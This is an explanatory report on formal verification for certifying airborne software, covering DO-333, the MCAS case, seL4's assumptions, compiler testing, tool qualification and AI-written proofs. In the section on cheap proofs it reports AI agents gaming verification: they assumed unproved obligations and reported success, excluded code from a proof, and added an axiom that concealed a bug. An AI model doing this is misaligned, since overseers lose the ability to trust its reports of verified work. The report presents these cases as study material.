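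A conservative model would let the power come on at any time without specifying a cause. Nobody could use it to prove that the power stays off, but it would still support the true conclusion that after x the power stays on until z. Simplifying a model this way cannot introduce false results, though it can make some true ones impossible to prove.

When a requirement is written in English, no proof can establish that the formal model represents it faithfully. Someone has to review the translation, and Brown and colleagues warn that this may be difficult if the formal statement differs greatly from the informal one. Joyce adds that it was not entirely clear what a certification authority would accept as a demonstration of faithfulness. Engineers also often build deliberately non-conservative models because they are good at exposing problems.

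### Which objectives a proof can satisfy

DO-178C already requires reviews and analyses of requirements, architecture and source code. Formal analysis fits easily among these, so the drafters left the objectives for them unchanged. The table combines the uses that Brown et al. and Joyce describe.

| Item | What a proof can show | What still needs review or tests |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | They comply with the system requirements, trace to them, are consistent and verifiable, and suit the target computer | Review of derived requirements and of the translation into formal notation |
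| Low-level requirements | The same, measured against the high-level requirements | The same reviews |
| Software architecture | It is consistent, fits the high-level requirements and keeps partitions separate | Review of any design standards that a tool cannot check |
| Source code | It complies with the low-level requirements and architecture, traces to them and is consistent | Review of any coding standards that a tool cannot check |
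| Executable object code | Its running time and stack usage are within limits, and it complies with both layers of requirements | Tests on the target computer, which remain mandatory |

A proof of compliance needs both the requirement and the item meant to satisfy it in formal notation, so a team cannot prove that code satisfies a requirement written only in English. Traceability needs two proofs, one that the lower-level items together satisfy the higher-level ones, and another that each lower-level item is necessary. A team could check necessity by removing an item and seeing whether the first proof still succeeds. If it does, the item may be unnecessary.

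Proof has a clear advantage for requirements that something must always or never happen, because no finite set of tests can verify them in general. Partitioning, for example, must ensure that programs sharing a processor never corrupt each other's memory or take each other's processor time. Rockwell Collins used the ACL2 theorem prover to verify the partitioning mechanism built into its AAMP7G processor, as *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes.

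Formal analysis can replace particular tests of the executable code, but not all of them. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain the primary means of verification of that code. A proof about machine code relies on a description of the processor, and a test on the target computer can reveal that the description is wrong.

### One flight guidance system and three methods

NASA expected applicants to need more help than DO-333 gives. In 2012 its Langley Research Center commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce guidance material for both applicants and authorities. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller use theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation on different aspects of one realistic example, a dual-channel flight guidance system. They concentrate on evidence for DO-178C's verification objectives and do not present a complete certification effort.

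A flight guidance system compares the aircraft's heading, altitude and speed with the values the crew has selected, and calculates pitch and roll commands to reduce the difference. A dual-channel system has two copies, one for each side of the aircraft. A much simpler system with invented requirements is enough to show how the three methods can support different objectives.

Suppose a high-level requirement is that the aircraft must turn to the selected heading by the shorter way. Headings are whole numbers from 0 to 359 degrees. The low-level requirement gives a formula for the turn *e*, where a positive number means right:

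e = ((target − actual + 180) mod 360) − 180

If the aircraft is heading 350 and the target is 10, the sum inside the inner brackets is −160. In mathematics, −160 mod 360 is 200, because −160 = −1 × 360 + 200. So *e* is 20, and the aircraft turns 20 degrees right, through north.

**Theorem proving** can show that this formula complies with the high-level requirement. For any two headings, let target − actual + 180 = 360*q* + *r*, where *q* is a whole number and 0 ≤ *r* < 360. Then e = *r* − 180, so the turn never exceeds 180 degrees in either direction. Also, e = target − actual − 360*q*, so the turn differs from the plain difference in headings by a whole number of circles and ends on the target. The argument also works for fractions of a degree, where testing every case would be impractical. However, an engineer may have to supply the step with *q* and *r*, since provers often handle remainders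 poorly.

The proof also exposes a gap in the high-level requirement, which does not specify which way to turn when the target is directly behind the aircraft and neither way is shorter. In that case, *e* is −180 and the aircraft turns left. The team should record this behavior as a derived requirement and send it to the safety engineers, because a proof cannot show whether turning left is acceptable.

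**Model checking** suits the mode logic, which decides whether the aircraft follows the selected heading or a navigation route. Suppose that pressing the heading button switches heading mode on and navigation mode off, and that reaching the route, called capture, does the opposite. The high-level requirement is that the two modes are never on together.

If the designer has written separate rules for each mode, and each rule gives priority to switching on, a model checker will quickly find a counterexample in which the pilot presses the button in the same computing cycle as the capture and both modes switch on. A tester who tries the two events one at a time would miss it. The designer could fix the logic by giving the pilot's button priority. A second run of the model checker could then support a claim that the low-level requirements comply with this high-level requirement. The result would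 not cover the heading formula, whose numbers would make the model much larger.

**Abstract interpretation** can check the source code. Suppose a programmer writes the formula in C like this:

```
r = (target - actual + 180) % 360;
e = r - 180;
```

The code has an error that is easy to miss. C's remainder operator keeps the sign of the number it divides, so with a heading of 350 and a target of 10, *r* is −160 rather than 200, and *e* is −340. The aircraft would turn left through 340 degrees.

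If the program then uses *r* as an index into a table of 360 roll commands, an abstract interpreter calculates that the sum lies in [−179, 539] and *r* in [−179, 359], and warns that the program may read outside the table. Adding 360 to any negative *r* changes its interval to [0, 359] and removes the warning.

This result would support the objective that the source code is accurate and consistent, which includes freedom from run-time errors, but it would not show that the code complies with its requirements. If the programmer had swapped the target and actual headings, every interval would be the same, but the aircraft would turn the wrong way. A deductive proof of the code against the formula would fail in both cases. The earlier proof about the formula would still hold, because it covered the low-level requirement and the mistake came later.

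### What replaces structural coverage

A proof executes no code, so structural coverage measures such as MC/DC do not apply to it. DO-333 instead addresses the purposes of structural coverage, which are to find missing tests, missing requirements, and dead or deactivated code. Brown and colleagues describe four objectives that together replace structural coverage.

- **Every requirement is fully covered.** A proof considers all inputs and paths, so it meets this objective if the team has verified all its assumptions.
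- **The set of requirements is complete.** The requirements must specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- **There are no unintended data flows.** No output may depend on an input unless a requirement calls for it.
- **The team has identified dead and deactivated code.** Engineers find it by review or analysis, just as they would when testing.

The mode logic above fails the second objective. Its requirements specified what happens when either the button press or the capture occurs alone, but not when both occur together. A table with a row for each combination of events would have shown the gap before anyone ran a model checker.

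Proving each requirement is not enough, because leftover code can satisfy the requirements and still cause unintended behavior. Suppose the roll command must never exceed 30 degrees, and the program still contains a branch from an early trial that sets the command to zero whenever a maintenance flag is on. The proof succeeds because zero is within the limit. But if the flag came on during a turn, the aircraft would level its wings and stop turning.

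Tests written from the requirements would probably leave this branch unexecuted, and structural coverage would reveal it. If proof replaces these tests, data-flow analysis has to reveal the branch instead, by showing that the roll command depends on a flag that no requirement mentions. A search for dead code would miss the branch, because it runs when the flag is on.

Completeness is the hardest of the four objectives to show. Many requirements limit an output without fixing its value, so a complete set has to specify much more than engineers usually write down. The set must also cover every intended function, and no tool can detect that one is missing if nobody wrote it down. The other objectives have difficulties too. A sound data-flow analysis may report dependencies that never occur, which engineers then have to investigate. Programmers also add defensive checks for values that should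 never arise, and an analyser may report these deliberate safeguards as unreachable code.

Joyce observed that engineers did not commonly use formal methods to look for unintended functions, and that some of the drafters saw no practical way to do it with the tools of the time. If a team cannot show that its requirements are complete, it has to go back to structural coverage.

The drafters concluded that a team could practically establish coverage for a component only by proof or by tests, not by combining the two. Joyce warned that a team could end up doing almost as much testing as if it had used no formal methods.

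A component might have ten requirements, each of which takes one week to test or half a week to prove. Testing them all would take ten weeks. Proving them all would take five, plus the work of showing completeness. But if one requirement cannot be proved, the team has to test it, and therefore needs structural coverage of the whole component. One test will not provide that coverage, so the team may have to run most of the others as well. In the worst case, it spends four and a half weeks on proofs and ten on tests, for a total of 14.5 weeks instead of the ten needed for testing alone.

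A team can limit this risk by working with small components, so that it can test code that is hard to prove separately from the rest. Airbus's unit proof fits this approach because it works function by function. The drafters did not rule out a practical way to combine the two kinds of coverage in future, and Joyce hoped researchers would find one.

### From source code to the compiled program

Aircraft run machine code, but most proofs are about source code. For a source-code proof to count as evidence about the executable, the team must show that the proved properties still hold after compilation. DO-333 adds an objective for this, called property preservation. Brown and colleagues compare it with the accepted practice of judging tests of the final system by coverage measured on the source code.

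The danger is that the compiler and the analyser may interpret the same source code differently. A programmer might write the following C code to catch a number that has grown too large:

```
if (x + 1 < x) alarm();
```

The C standard does not define what happens when an ordinary signed integer overflows. A compiler may therefore assume that overflow never happens, treat the condition meant to detect it as always false, and remove the line. But on many processors, adding one to the largest signed integer gives the smallest, and an analyser that assumes this behaviour will conclude that the alarm sounds when *x* is at its maximum. If the compiler has removed the line, this proof about the source code does not hold for the software on the aircraft.

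One way to prevent this is to turn off the compiler's optimisations, so that each source construct produces a recognisable pattern of instructions, and then check that each pattern matches the meaning of its source construct. The analyser must also use the same rules as the compiler. In this example, a proof that no addition in the program can overflow would make the disagreement harmless, but would also show that the alarm can never sound.

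The alternative is to analyse the machine code directly. Brown and colleagues accept object code as a formal model if the analysis gives each instruction the same meaning as the target hardware does. This avoids the question of what the compiler preserved, but machine code is harder to relate to requirements about headings and modes. Source code does not determine how long a program takes to run, so there is little choice but to analyse execution time from the binary, as aiT does.

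### Cost and uptake

Supporters of formal methods argue that they save money mainly by catching mistakes early. Brown and colleagues write that most software errors now come from requirements, and that using a formal notation forces the writer to face questions that would otherwise wait until coding. They expect early detection generally to save more effort than building the models takes. Joyce, Beecher and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Uses of Formal Methods in Development of Airborne Software*, add that reworking requirements costs much more once engineers are integrating the whole system. They also think replacing some tests with proofs could save money, citing experience with engine control software.

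These arguments are plausible, but they come from people who helped develop the methods or the guidance, and they don't include measured savings. Even Airbus's figure for savings on design and unit verification was an expectation rather than a measurement. A convincing comparison would need two similar projects, one with proofs and one without, and would include the cost of training, tools and meeting the extra coverage objectives.

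Finding errors is also a different aim from saving money on tests, and a company can pursue it without claiming certification credit. Miller, Whalen and Cofer (2010), in *Software Model Checking Takes Off*, describe three industrial uses of model checking and consider it more likely than testing to find design errors. They conclude that formal verification can work well on real systems if automated tools support it properly. A company can run a model checker on an early design, fix the errors it finds and then test as usual. It pays for both model checking and testing, but does not have to justify the method's soundness, prove that its models are conservative or replace structural coverage.

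Credit also requires confidence in the tools. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* reports that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified, although using them for certification credit generally requires it. A cautious project manager therefore has good reasons to keep testing, especially since questions about evidence remain unanswered and completeness is difficult to show.

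Formal methods may be more common than they appear. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, written from experience at Rockwell Collins, suggests that people overlook successful uses because the technology gets a new name or because they still associate formal methods with early prototypes. Companies also have little need to publicise their work.

Later work at the same company, by then called Collins Aerospace, is an example of this less visible use. A presentation on certification tools (Collins Aerospace, 2019) described software that translates designs from Simulink and the related tool Stateflow into a form that a model checker can analyse. The company wanted its formal tools to automate peer reviews, structural tests and process documents, which take a lot of labour.

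A model checker can generate tests because its counterexamples are sequences of inputs. If an engineer uses it to check the claim that a certain branch never runs, and the claim is false, the counterexample is a test that runs the branch. The team can then execute that test on the target computer and measure coverage in the usual way. DO-178C still requires tests to come from requirements, so this works best when the design model itself serves as the low-level requirements. The applicant then submits test results, which the authority has long known how to judge, and does not need credit for a proof.

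## What remains unproved when the proof is finished

A finished proof shows that a program satisfies its specification, provided that the model of the hardware is accurate and the proof tool and compiler work correctly. Engineers have found errors in specifications, hardware models, proof tools and compilers, and the errors that killed the most people were in a specification.

### The specification: MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

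The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

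A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate MCAS. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with their switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved it again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The US accident investigation board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) reports that the stabiliser moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes, and that the crew did not fully counter the last few movements.

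The FAA (2020) listed the problems with MCAS, including its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the lack of a limit on their combined effect. These were design flaws rather than coding mistakes, so a proof that the code met its requirements would probably have succeeded.

The design followed from a misjudged hazard. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design that one bad sensor could defeat, because no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. Boeing based its rating partly on simulator sessions in which engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots coped. The engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor, so those pilots did not face the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that the same fault set off on the accident flights.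 Boeing also assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would immediately trim away the extra control force.

JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as MCAS changed. Engineers had designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds. The review's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote that as systems grow more complex, complying with every regulation does not necessarily ensure safety.

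A model checker might have exposed the danger if someone had given it the right property and assumptions. Suppose each MCAS command moves the stabiliser 2 units nose-down, the pilots reverse 1 unit before the next command, and they can hold the aircraft level if the stabiliser is no more than 4 units out. After *n* commands, the stabiliser is *n* + 1 units out, so the fourth command exceeds the limit. But if engineers assume in the model that pilots always correct each movement fully, the stabiliser never goes beyond 2 units, and the model checker proves the design safe. Engineers would need experiments with pilots to find out which assumption was right.

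Formal verification could have caught a lesser fault. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn the crew when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator. An attempt to prove that the display software did what Boeing originally intended would have failed.

Boeing's new control law compares both sensors, allows one activation per high-angle event, and stops moving the stabiliser before it leaves the pilots with too little control. A team could try to prove that the software meets each of these requirements, but the requirements themselves were agreed on only after two accidents and a review on which the FAA spent more than 60,000 hours.

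### What the seL4 proof covers and assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. It is the best-known example of a proved program, and its developers have published a careful list of what they did not prove. The original report, *seL4*, describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. Its proof took about 22 person-years, according to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025).

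The main result is functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification describes. This rules out buffer overflows and many other common errors. Further proofs concern integrity and confidentiality, which limit what one program can change in another or learn about it. On some processors, automatic tools also prove that the compiled binary matches the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler and linker. The proofs cover the kernel only in particular processor configurations.

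seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to take on trust.

| Assumption | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct initial state |
| Hardware | The processor matches its formal model, and nobody has tampered with it |
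| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly |
| Direct memory access | Devices that write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly |
| Information leaks | For confidentiality only, the model includes every relevant channel, which the developers know to be false for timing |

A single item on such a list can matter a great deal. With direct memory access, for example, a network card can copy incoming data straight into memory. If its driver gives it the wrong address, the card can overwrite the kernel, and the proof about the kernel's own code does not prevent this. The developers therefore require that drivers for such devices be verified too.

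Virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs, is a less clear case. The team proved conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, but people judged the list of conditions complete without using the proof tool to check it. The developers argue that listing the assumptions is still a great advantage, because reviewers can concentrate on a few specific items rather than thousands of lines of code.

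### The model of the hardware

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) removed several of these assumptions in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, which proves properties of xv6, a small teaching operating system. Their proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it covers the boot code and assembly and does not depend on the compiler. It still depends on a published formal model of the RISC-V processor, which they combined with their own models of memory, disk and other devices.

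The processor model contained an error. Page tables record which memory each program may use, and the hardware marks an entry when a processor core uses it. In the model, the core wrote the marked entry back without checking that it was still valid. If another core had just deleted the entry to free the memory, this write restored the entry. The model's maintainers agreed that this was a mistake and received a fix.

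Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the error because it stopped them from completing a proof. An error that makes the model behave better than the real machine is more dangerous, because it makes proofs easier. To look for such errors, they ran 77 tests on a software emulator and repeated the applicable ones on a commercial circuit board and a simulated processor. The results differed from the model in 35 ways, many of them harmless. But the model's disk carried out requests in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to change the model and revise the proofs about the disk driver. The tests cannot rule out other such differences.

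### The compiler and the code around the proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves like the source program. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the outputs of the compiled programs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

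Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in the compilers they tested. They also found errors in CompCert, in parts that the proof did not cover, such as the front end that reads the source code. Two arose because the model of the target processor did not limit the size of a number that an instruction could hold. After the developers fixed the errors, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no case where the new version silently generated wrong code. Csmith found bugs in the optimisation passes of every other compiler tested, but none in CompCert's verified passes.

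Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three verified systems in which several computers cooperate, for example to keep copies of the same data, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, files and operating system. Three were in specifications and two in verification tools. None was in the communication protocols that the developers had proved correct. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

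Proved code can also depend on a runtime, the support code that manages memory while a program runs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in the proof language Lean. In 105 million test runs, an AI agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but found one in Lean's runtime. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes and computes that sum in 64 bits. If the size listed in a damaged file is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program may write far more data than the reserved space can hold. A second bug, which crashed the program, was in a file reader that nobody had proved correct.

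These studies support the use of proof where teams applied it. They also show that the remaining tests should target the boundary between proved and unproved code.

### Qualifying the proof tool

An aircraft developer who relies on a prover also needs evidence that the prover works. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, describes how to provide that evidence through tool qualification. A tool needs qualification only if the team uses its output to eliminate, reduce or automate a required activity without otherwise checking that output. An ordinary compiler usually does not need qualification because the team tests the executable code it produces.

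DO-178C sets three criteria for classifying tools by the harm they could do. The criterion a tool meets and the software's assurance level determine the tool's qualification level, which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| Criterion | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so it could introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
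| 2. The tool could miss an error, and the team also uses its result to drop or reduce other verification or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, but the team uses it only for the activity it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An automatic code generator falls under criterion 1. Rapita Systems notes that testing tools at the strictest levels is nearly as demanding as testing level A software. An analyser that proves the absence of overflow falls under criterion 3 if it only replaces a review of the source code for overflow. The analyser falls under criterion 2 if the team also uses the proof to justify leaving overflow checks out of the program.

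Even for level A software, a prover needs qualification to no more than TQL-4. This makes qualification feasible, but tests cannot show that a prover never accepts a false proof. DO-333 separately requires a justification of soundness, which addresses part of this problem.

Companies had so little experience with qualifying such tools that NASA paid for trials between 2014 and 2016. *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, describes one led by Kestrel Technology. The team simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, and CodeHawk, an abstract interpreter. It also studied which questions of soundness could affect qualification, and how to reduce the risk when one tool passes its results to another. NASA published the resulting documents as examples for applicants and authorities. The trials show what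 a qualification package for such tools can look like, but not whether an authority would accept one, since they were simulations.

In a parallel study, Wagner and Cofer considered whether a team could avoid qualifying a complicated model checker. The model checker would record its reasoning in a certificate, which a much simpler program would check. Only the simpler program would need qualification.

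The earlier example of two elevator computers shows why checking can be easier than searching. The ten reachable states that the model checker found after the repair could serve as the certificate. The certificate checker would confirm that the starting state is on the list, that every event leads from a listed state to another listed state, and that no listed state has both computers active. These checks are enough to prove the property, even if the program that compiled the list has bugs. Certificates for larger models use logical formulas instead of lists, but the principle is the same.

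### Proofs written by AI

With a separate checker, proofs can also come from an untrusted source, such as a large language model, because the checker rejects wrong proofs.

At the end of 2025, researchers were still measuring how well language models handled single proofs. For *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) collected 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust. By the following summer, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) had reported that general coding agents did better than tools built specially for such proofs, and other teams were using these agents on whole programs.

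The xv6 project is the most ambitious of these. Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed Anthropic's Claude Code agents, which wrote most of the project's 1.6 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq. The work took 102 days, cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. One theorem states that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages.

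At 6,657 lines, xv6 is not much smaller than seL4, yet verifying it took far less effort than the 22 person-years spent on seL4. But the two projects proved different things. The xv6 theorems do not show that the system ever responds, or that one program cannot obtain another's secret data. The xv6 work also relied on leading experts on operating systems, who typed 6,058 prompts. They found the agents good at completing proofs but poor at inventing the abstractions that made those proofs manageable.

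*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, the language Lockheed Martin adopted for the C-130J. The tools proved 49,280 obligations, but for most of the software the agents proved only the absence of run-time errors. For one encryption scheme, supervising the agents took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and prove a comparable program. Six weeks is about 240 working hours, so the time fell by a factor of about 40, or about 20 once Philipp includes review and preparation, though this is only one comparison.

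OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, applied the approach to widely used open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project's agents proved that 239 small test programs, which exercise 123 libraries, never crash on any input below 64 megabytes. The project also found hundreds of bugs.

Completing a whole program remains harder than completing an individual proof. In *Vero* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3% of the specifications it received but completed a smaller share of programs. If a program had 20 specifications and the model had an independent 87.3% chance of satisfying each, it would satisfy all 20 only about 7% of the time.

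### When proofs are cheap

Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove something to deciding what to prove. They give the example of a library that reads data in pieces. It should limit each request to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly uses the total size of the data as the limit. With 64 bytes of data, a first request for 40 bytes works. A second request for 40 should return the remaining 24, but the library reads 40 and goes 16 bytes past the end. A test program of the kind OSS-Verify uses might read only once. An agent could then correctly prove that the test program never crashes, and users might wrongly conclude that the library is safe.

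Other projects ran into the same problem. One of Philipp's agents swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof obligation succeeded because no specification mentioned the fields' order, and the mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation of the same protocol. In the xv6 project, an early theorem about recovery after a power failure was true but useless, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the authors had not read in full.

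Agents may also get a proof accepted by weakening what has to be proved. Philipp's agent, unable to prove some obligations, told the tool to assume them and reported success. When Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof. In the xv6 project, an agent added an axiom that concealed a bug. Rocq can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so people can detect this trick, but only if they read the list.

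Reviewers of the xv6 development don't need to read the 1.6 million lines that a machine checks, but they do need to read the definitions that give its main theorem a meaning. These run to 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 for the processor model. Reading them is far less work than reading the proof, but it still takes effort, and a mistake in the definitions would leave every proof valid.

### Using AI on the specification

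AI can also help to write specifications. Lim and colleagues have agents read a library's code and documentation, work out the rules for using it, and write a program that tries every permitted sequence of calls. For the library above, those sequences include reading twice, so an attempted proof would expose the bug. The team checked the results by hand and published them for 29 libraries. These programs are harder to prove than the simple tests, and the team has offered them as open challenges. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports AI charges of about $0.62 for writing specifications, and contrasts its running time with a manual project that took five months.

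Specifications are also easier to test when proofs take little effort. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes gave an agent a draft that they expected to be wrong, then located the mistake by looking at where the proof failed. Other agents found further problems when they reviewed a design. In some tasks, a specification is available from the start. Theorem's *lf-lean* translates proofs and programs from Rocq to Lean, and since the translation must match the original, a tool can generate the correctness condition. AI models translated 97% of 1,276 statements this way.

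The evidence on harder cases is less encouraging. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested agents on real software problems, and they solved 85.0% without a specification. Asking them to write their own specification and prove their solution against it did not help. When the researchers supplied a correct specification to prove against, the agents solved up to 96.2%. Less than half of that gain came from the specification revealing which functions to change.

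Philipp suggests having several agents work independently from the same standard and comparing their results. This would catch some misreadings, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that agents, like human programmers, may all misread the same passages. Philipp also proposes that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications, which would remove the need to interpret the text.

Neither proposal would have been enough for MCAS. An AI reviewer might well have asked what would happen if one sensor failed, and that question could have saved lives. But the answer depended on how quickly pilots would recognise the problem with several alarms going off at once, which the reviewer could not have learned from any standard or existing code.

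## Why approval applies to one fixed version

Boeing's hazard assessments fell behind as the design of MCAS changed. To keep the evidence matched to the design, aviation authorities expect developers to link every review, test and proof to an identified version of the software. The approval covers only that version, and anyone who changes it has to work out which evidence still applies.

### Identifying the approved version

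When developers release a version, they freeze its requirements, code, test results and other records as a baseline, the starting point for any later change. A Software Configuration Index lists exactly what the version contains. A second index records the compilers, tools and computers the team used, so that engineers can reproduce those conditions years later.

According to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the approved design includes the requirements, design description, source code, executable code, configuration index and accomplishment summary. So if an engineer changes a single constant and recompiles, the new executable is not part of the approved design.

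FAA inspectors also check that the software under test is the approved version. They confirm that the files came from the controlled library, that engineers followed the approved build and loading instructions, and that the part numbers and integrity checks match. A typical integrity check is a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file that will almost certainly differ if the file has changed.

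### A change of two degrees

Suppose a level A flight control program has a protection function that lowers the nose at a high angle of attack. For each degree above 12, it adds half a degree of nose-down elevator. The sensor reads at most 30 degrees, so the correction is at most (30 − 12)/2 = 9 degrees. Another function adds this to the pilots' command, which can reach 15 degrees, so the total never exceeds 24 degrees, the largest command the elevator can accept.

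Test pilots find that the protection starts too late, and engineers propose lowering the threshold to 10. They open a problem report against the released baseline and do a change impact analysis. The FAA expects this analysis to establish how far the change extends, what it affects and what the team must verify again. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) advises examining the items the change affects as well as those it modifies, and lists tools, processors, configuration data and interfaces among the things to consider.

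ARP4754B, the guideline for aircraft systems, has four categories for this purpose. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* lists them as unmodified and unaffected, affected, modified, and new. They might apply to this program as follows.

| Item | Category | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that state the threshold | Modified | Review them and reassess safety |
| Protection function | Modified | Review the code, repeat its proof, write tests around 10 degrees and measure coverage again |
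| Function that adds the two commands | Affected | Check that its proof still holds and repeat the tests that run both functions together |
| Stall warning, which sounds at 11 degrees | Affected | Check that it still sounds before the protection acts |
| Complete executable | Modified | Rebuild it, check again for run-time errors, confirm its running time and repeat selected tests on the target computer |
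| Maintenance log | Unmodified and unaffected | Keep the existing evidence |

Tests written for the old version can mislead. An input of 11 degrees used to leave the protection off, but now turns it on. The test's expected result is out of date, and if this was the only test in which the protection stayed off, the tests no longer cover both outcomes of that decision.

The analysis also shows two problems in code that nobody changed. The correction can now reach (30 − 10)/2 = 10 degrees, which brings the total to 25 degrees, one more than the elevator accepts. The stall warning also now sounds after the protection has begun to lower the nose. The team could cap the correction at 9 degrees and move the warning to 9 degrees, but the cap needs its own requirement and tests, and the earlier warning may require revising the flight manual.

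### Minor and major changes

The applicant must also classify the change. According to AIA, an American aerospace trade association, the applicant uses the impact analysis both to classify the change by its risk and to determine from its nature what engineers must verify again (AIA, 2022).

Under EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, a minor change has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and every other change is major. A change to level A or B executable code is normally major, unless it only varies a parameter within a range the applicant has already verified. Lowering the threshold to 10 is therefore major. A change within a verified range may also be major, because EASA's general criteria include any change that affects a function whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. An applicant can ask the agency to reclassify such a change.

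An application to EASA for a change must identify the configuration to be changed, every area the change alters or affects, and the requirements for which the applicant must show compliance again. The United States also has separate approval routes for minor and major changes, which a draft FAA circular (2009) places in sections 21.95 and 21.97 of the federal regulations.

### When proofs survive a change

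Contracts can limit how many proofs a team has to repeat. The proof for the function that adds the two commands uses only the protection function's contract, which guarantees a correction between 0 and 9 degrees. The revised protection function, with its cap, still meets this contract, so the team repeats only that function's proof. Without the cap, the contract would have to allow 10 degrees, and the proof that the total stays within 24 degrees would fail.

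A contract guarantees only the properties it specifies. This one limits the correction but not when it begins, so every proof could succeed even if the stall warning came too late.

Proofs can also stop applying when the code stays the same. If the airline fits a sensor that reads up to 40 degrees, the original function can produce a correction of (40 − 12)/2 = 14. With a new compiler, engineers have to check again whether the proved properties survive compilation, and a new processor invalidates the bound on running time. Some analyses cannot be divided by function. The analysis of running time is one of these because of the cache, so engineers have to repeat it for the complete new program.

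### Parameters with a verified range

Some values cannot be known when the authority approves the software. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), an informational paper from a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, describes a level A engine controller whose pressure sensor needs individual calibration. An error in the sensor reading can make the engine flame out. The factory measures each sensor and loads a table of corrections into memory as a file separate from the program. DO-178C calls such a file a parameter data item.

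There could be thousands of different tables, so nobody can approve them one by one. Instead, the developers specify the table's size and the range of each value, and verify beforehand that the program works within those limits. The factory checks each table during the acceptance test.

Rigging data match a flight control system to an individual aircraft. The program usually rejects invalid values, but the Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that a wrong value inside the valid range could still endanger the aircraft. The applicant therefore has to plan how the manufacturer will verify the data as well as the program. Other data, such as the definitions of messages on a data bus, are usually complete before certification, and changing them requires an impact analysis, new verification and recertification.

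The designers of the protection function could have made its threshold a parameter between 12 and 15. One proof would then bound the correction for every permitted value, since (30 − *t*)/2 is at most 9 whenever *t* is at least 12. Simulations and flight tests would still have to show that the aircraft handles safely across the range. A later change from 12 to 13 would need no new code or proof, but a change to 10 would need both.

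Verifying a range of parameter values becomes harder when the parameters interact. Twenty parameters, each set to only its highest or lowest value, have 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, and the worst combination may involve values in between.

### Software that airlines can load or modify

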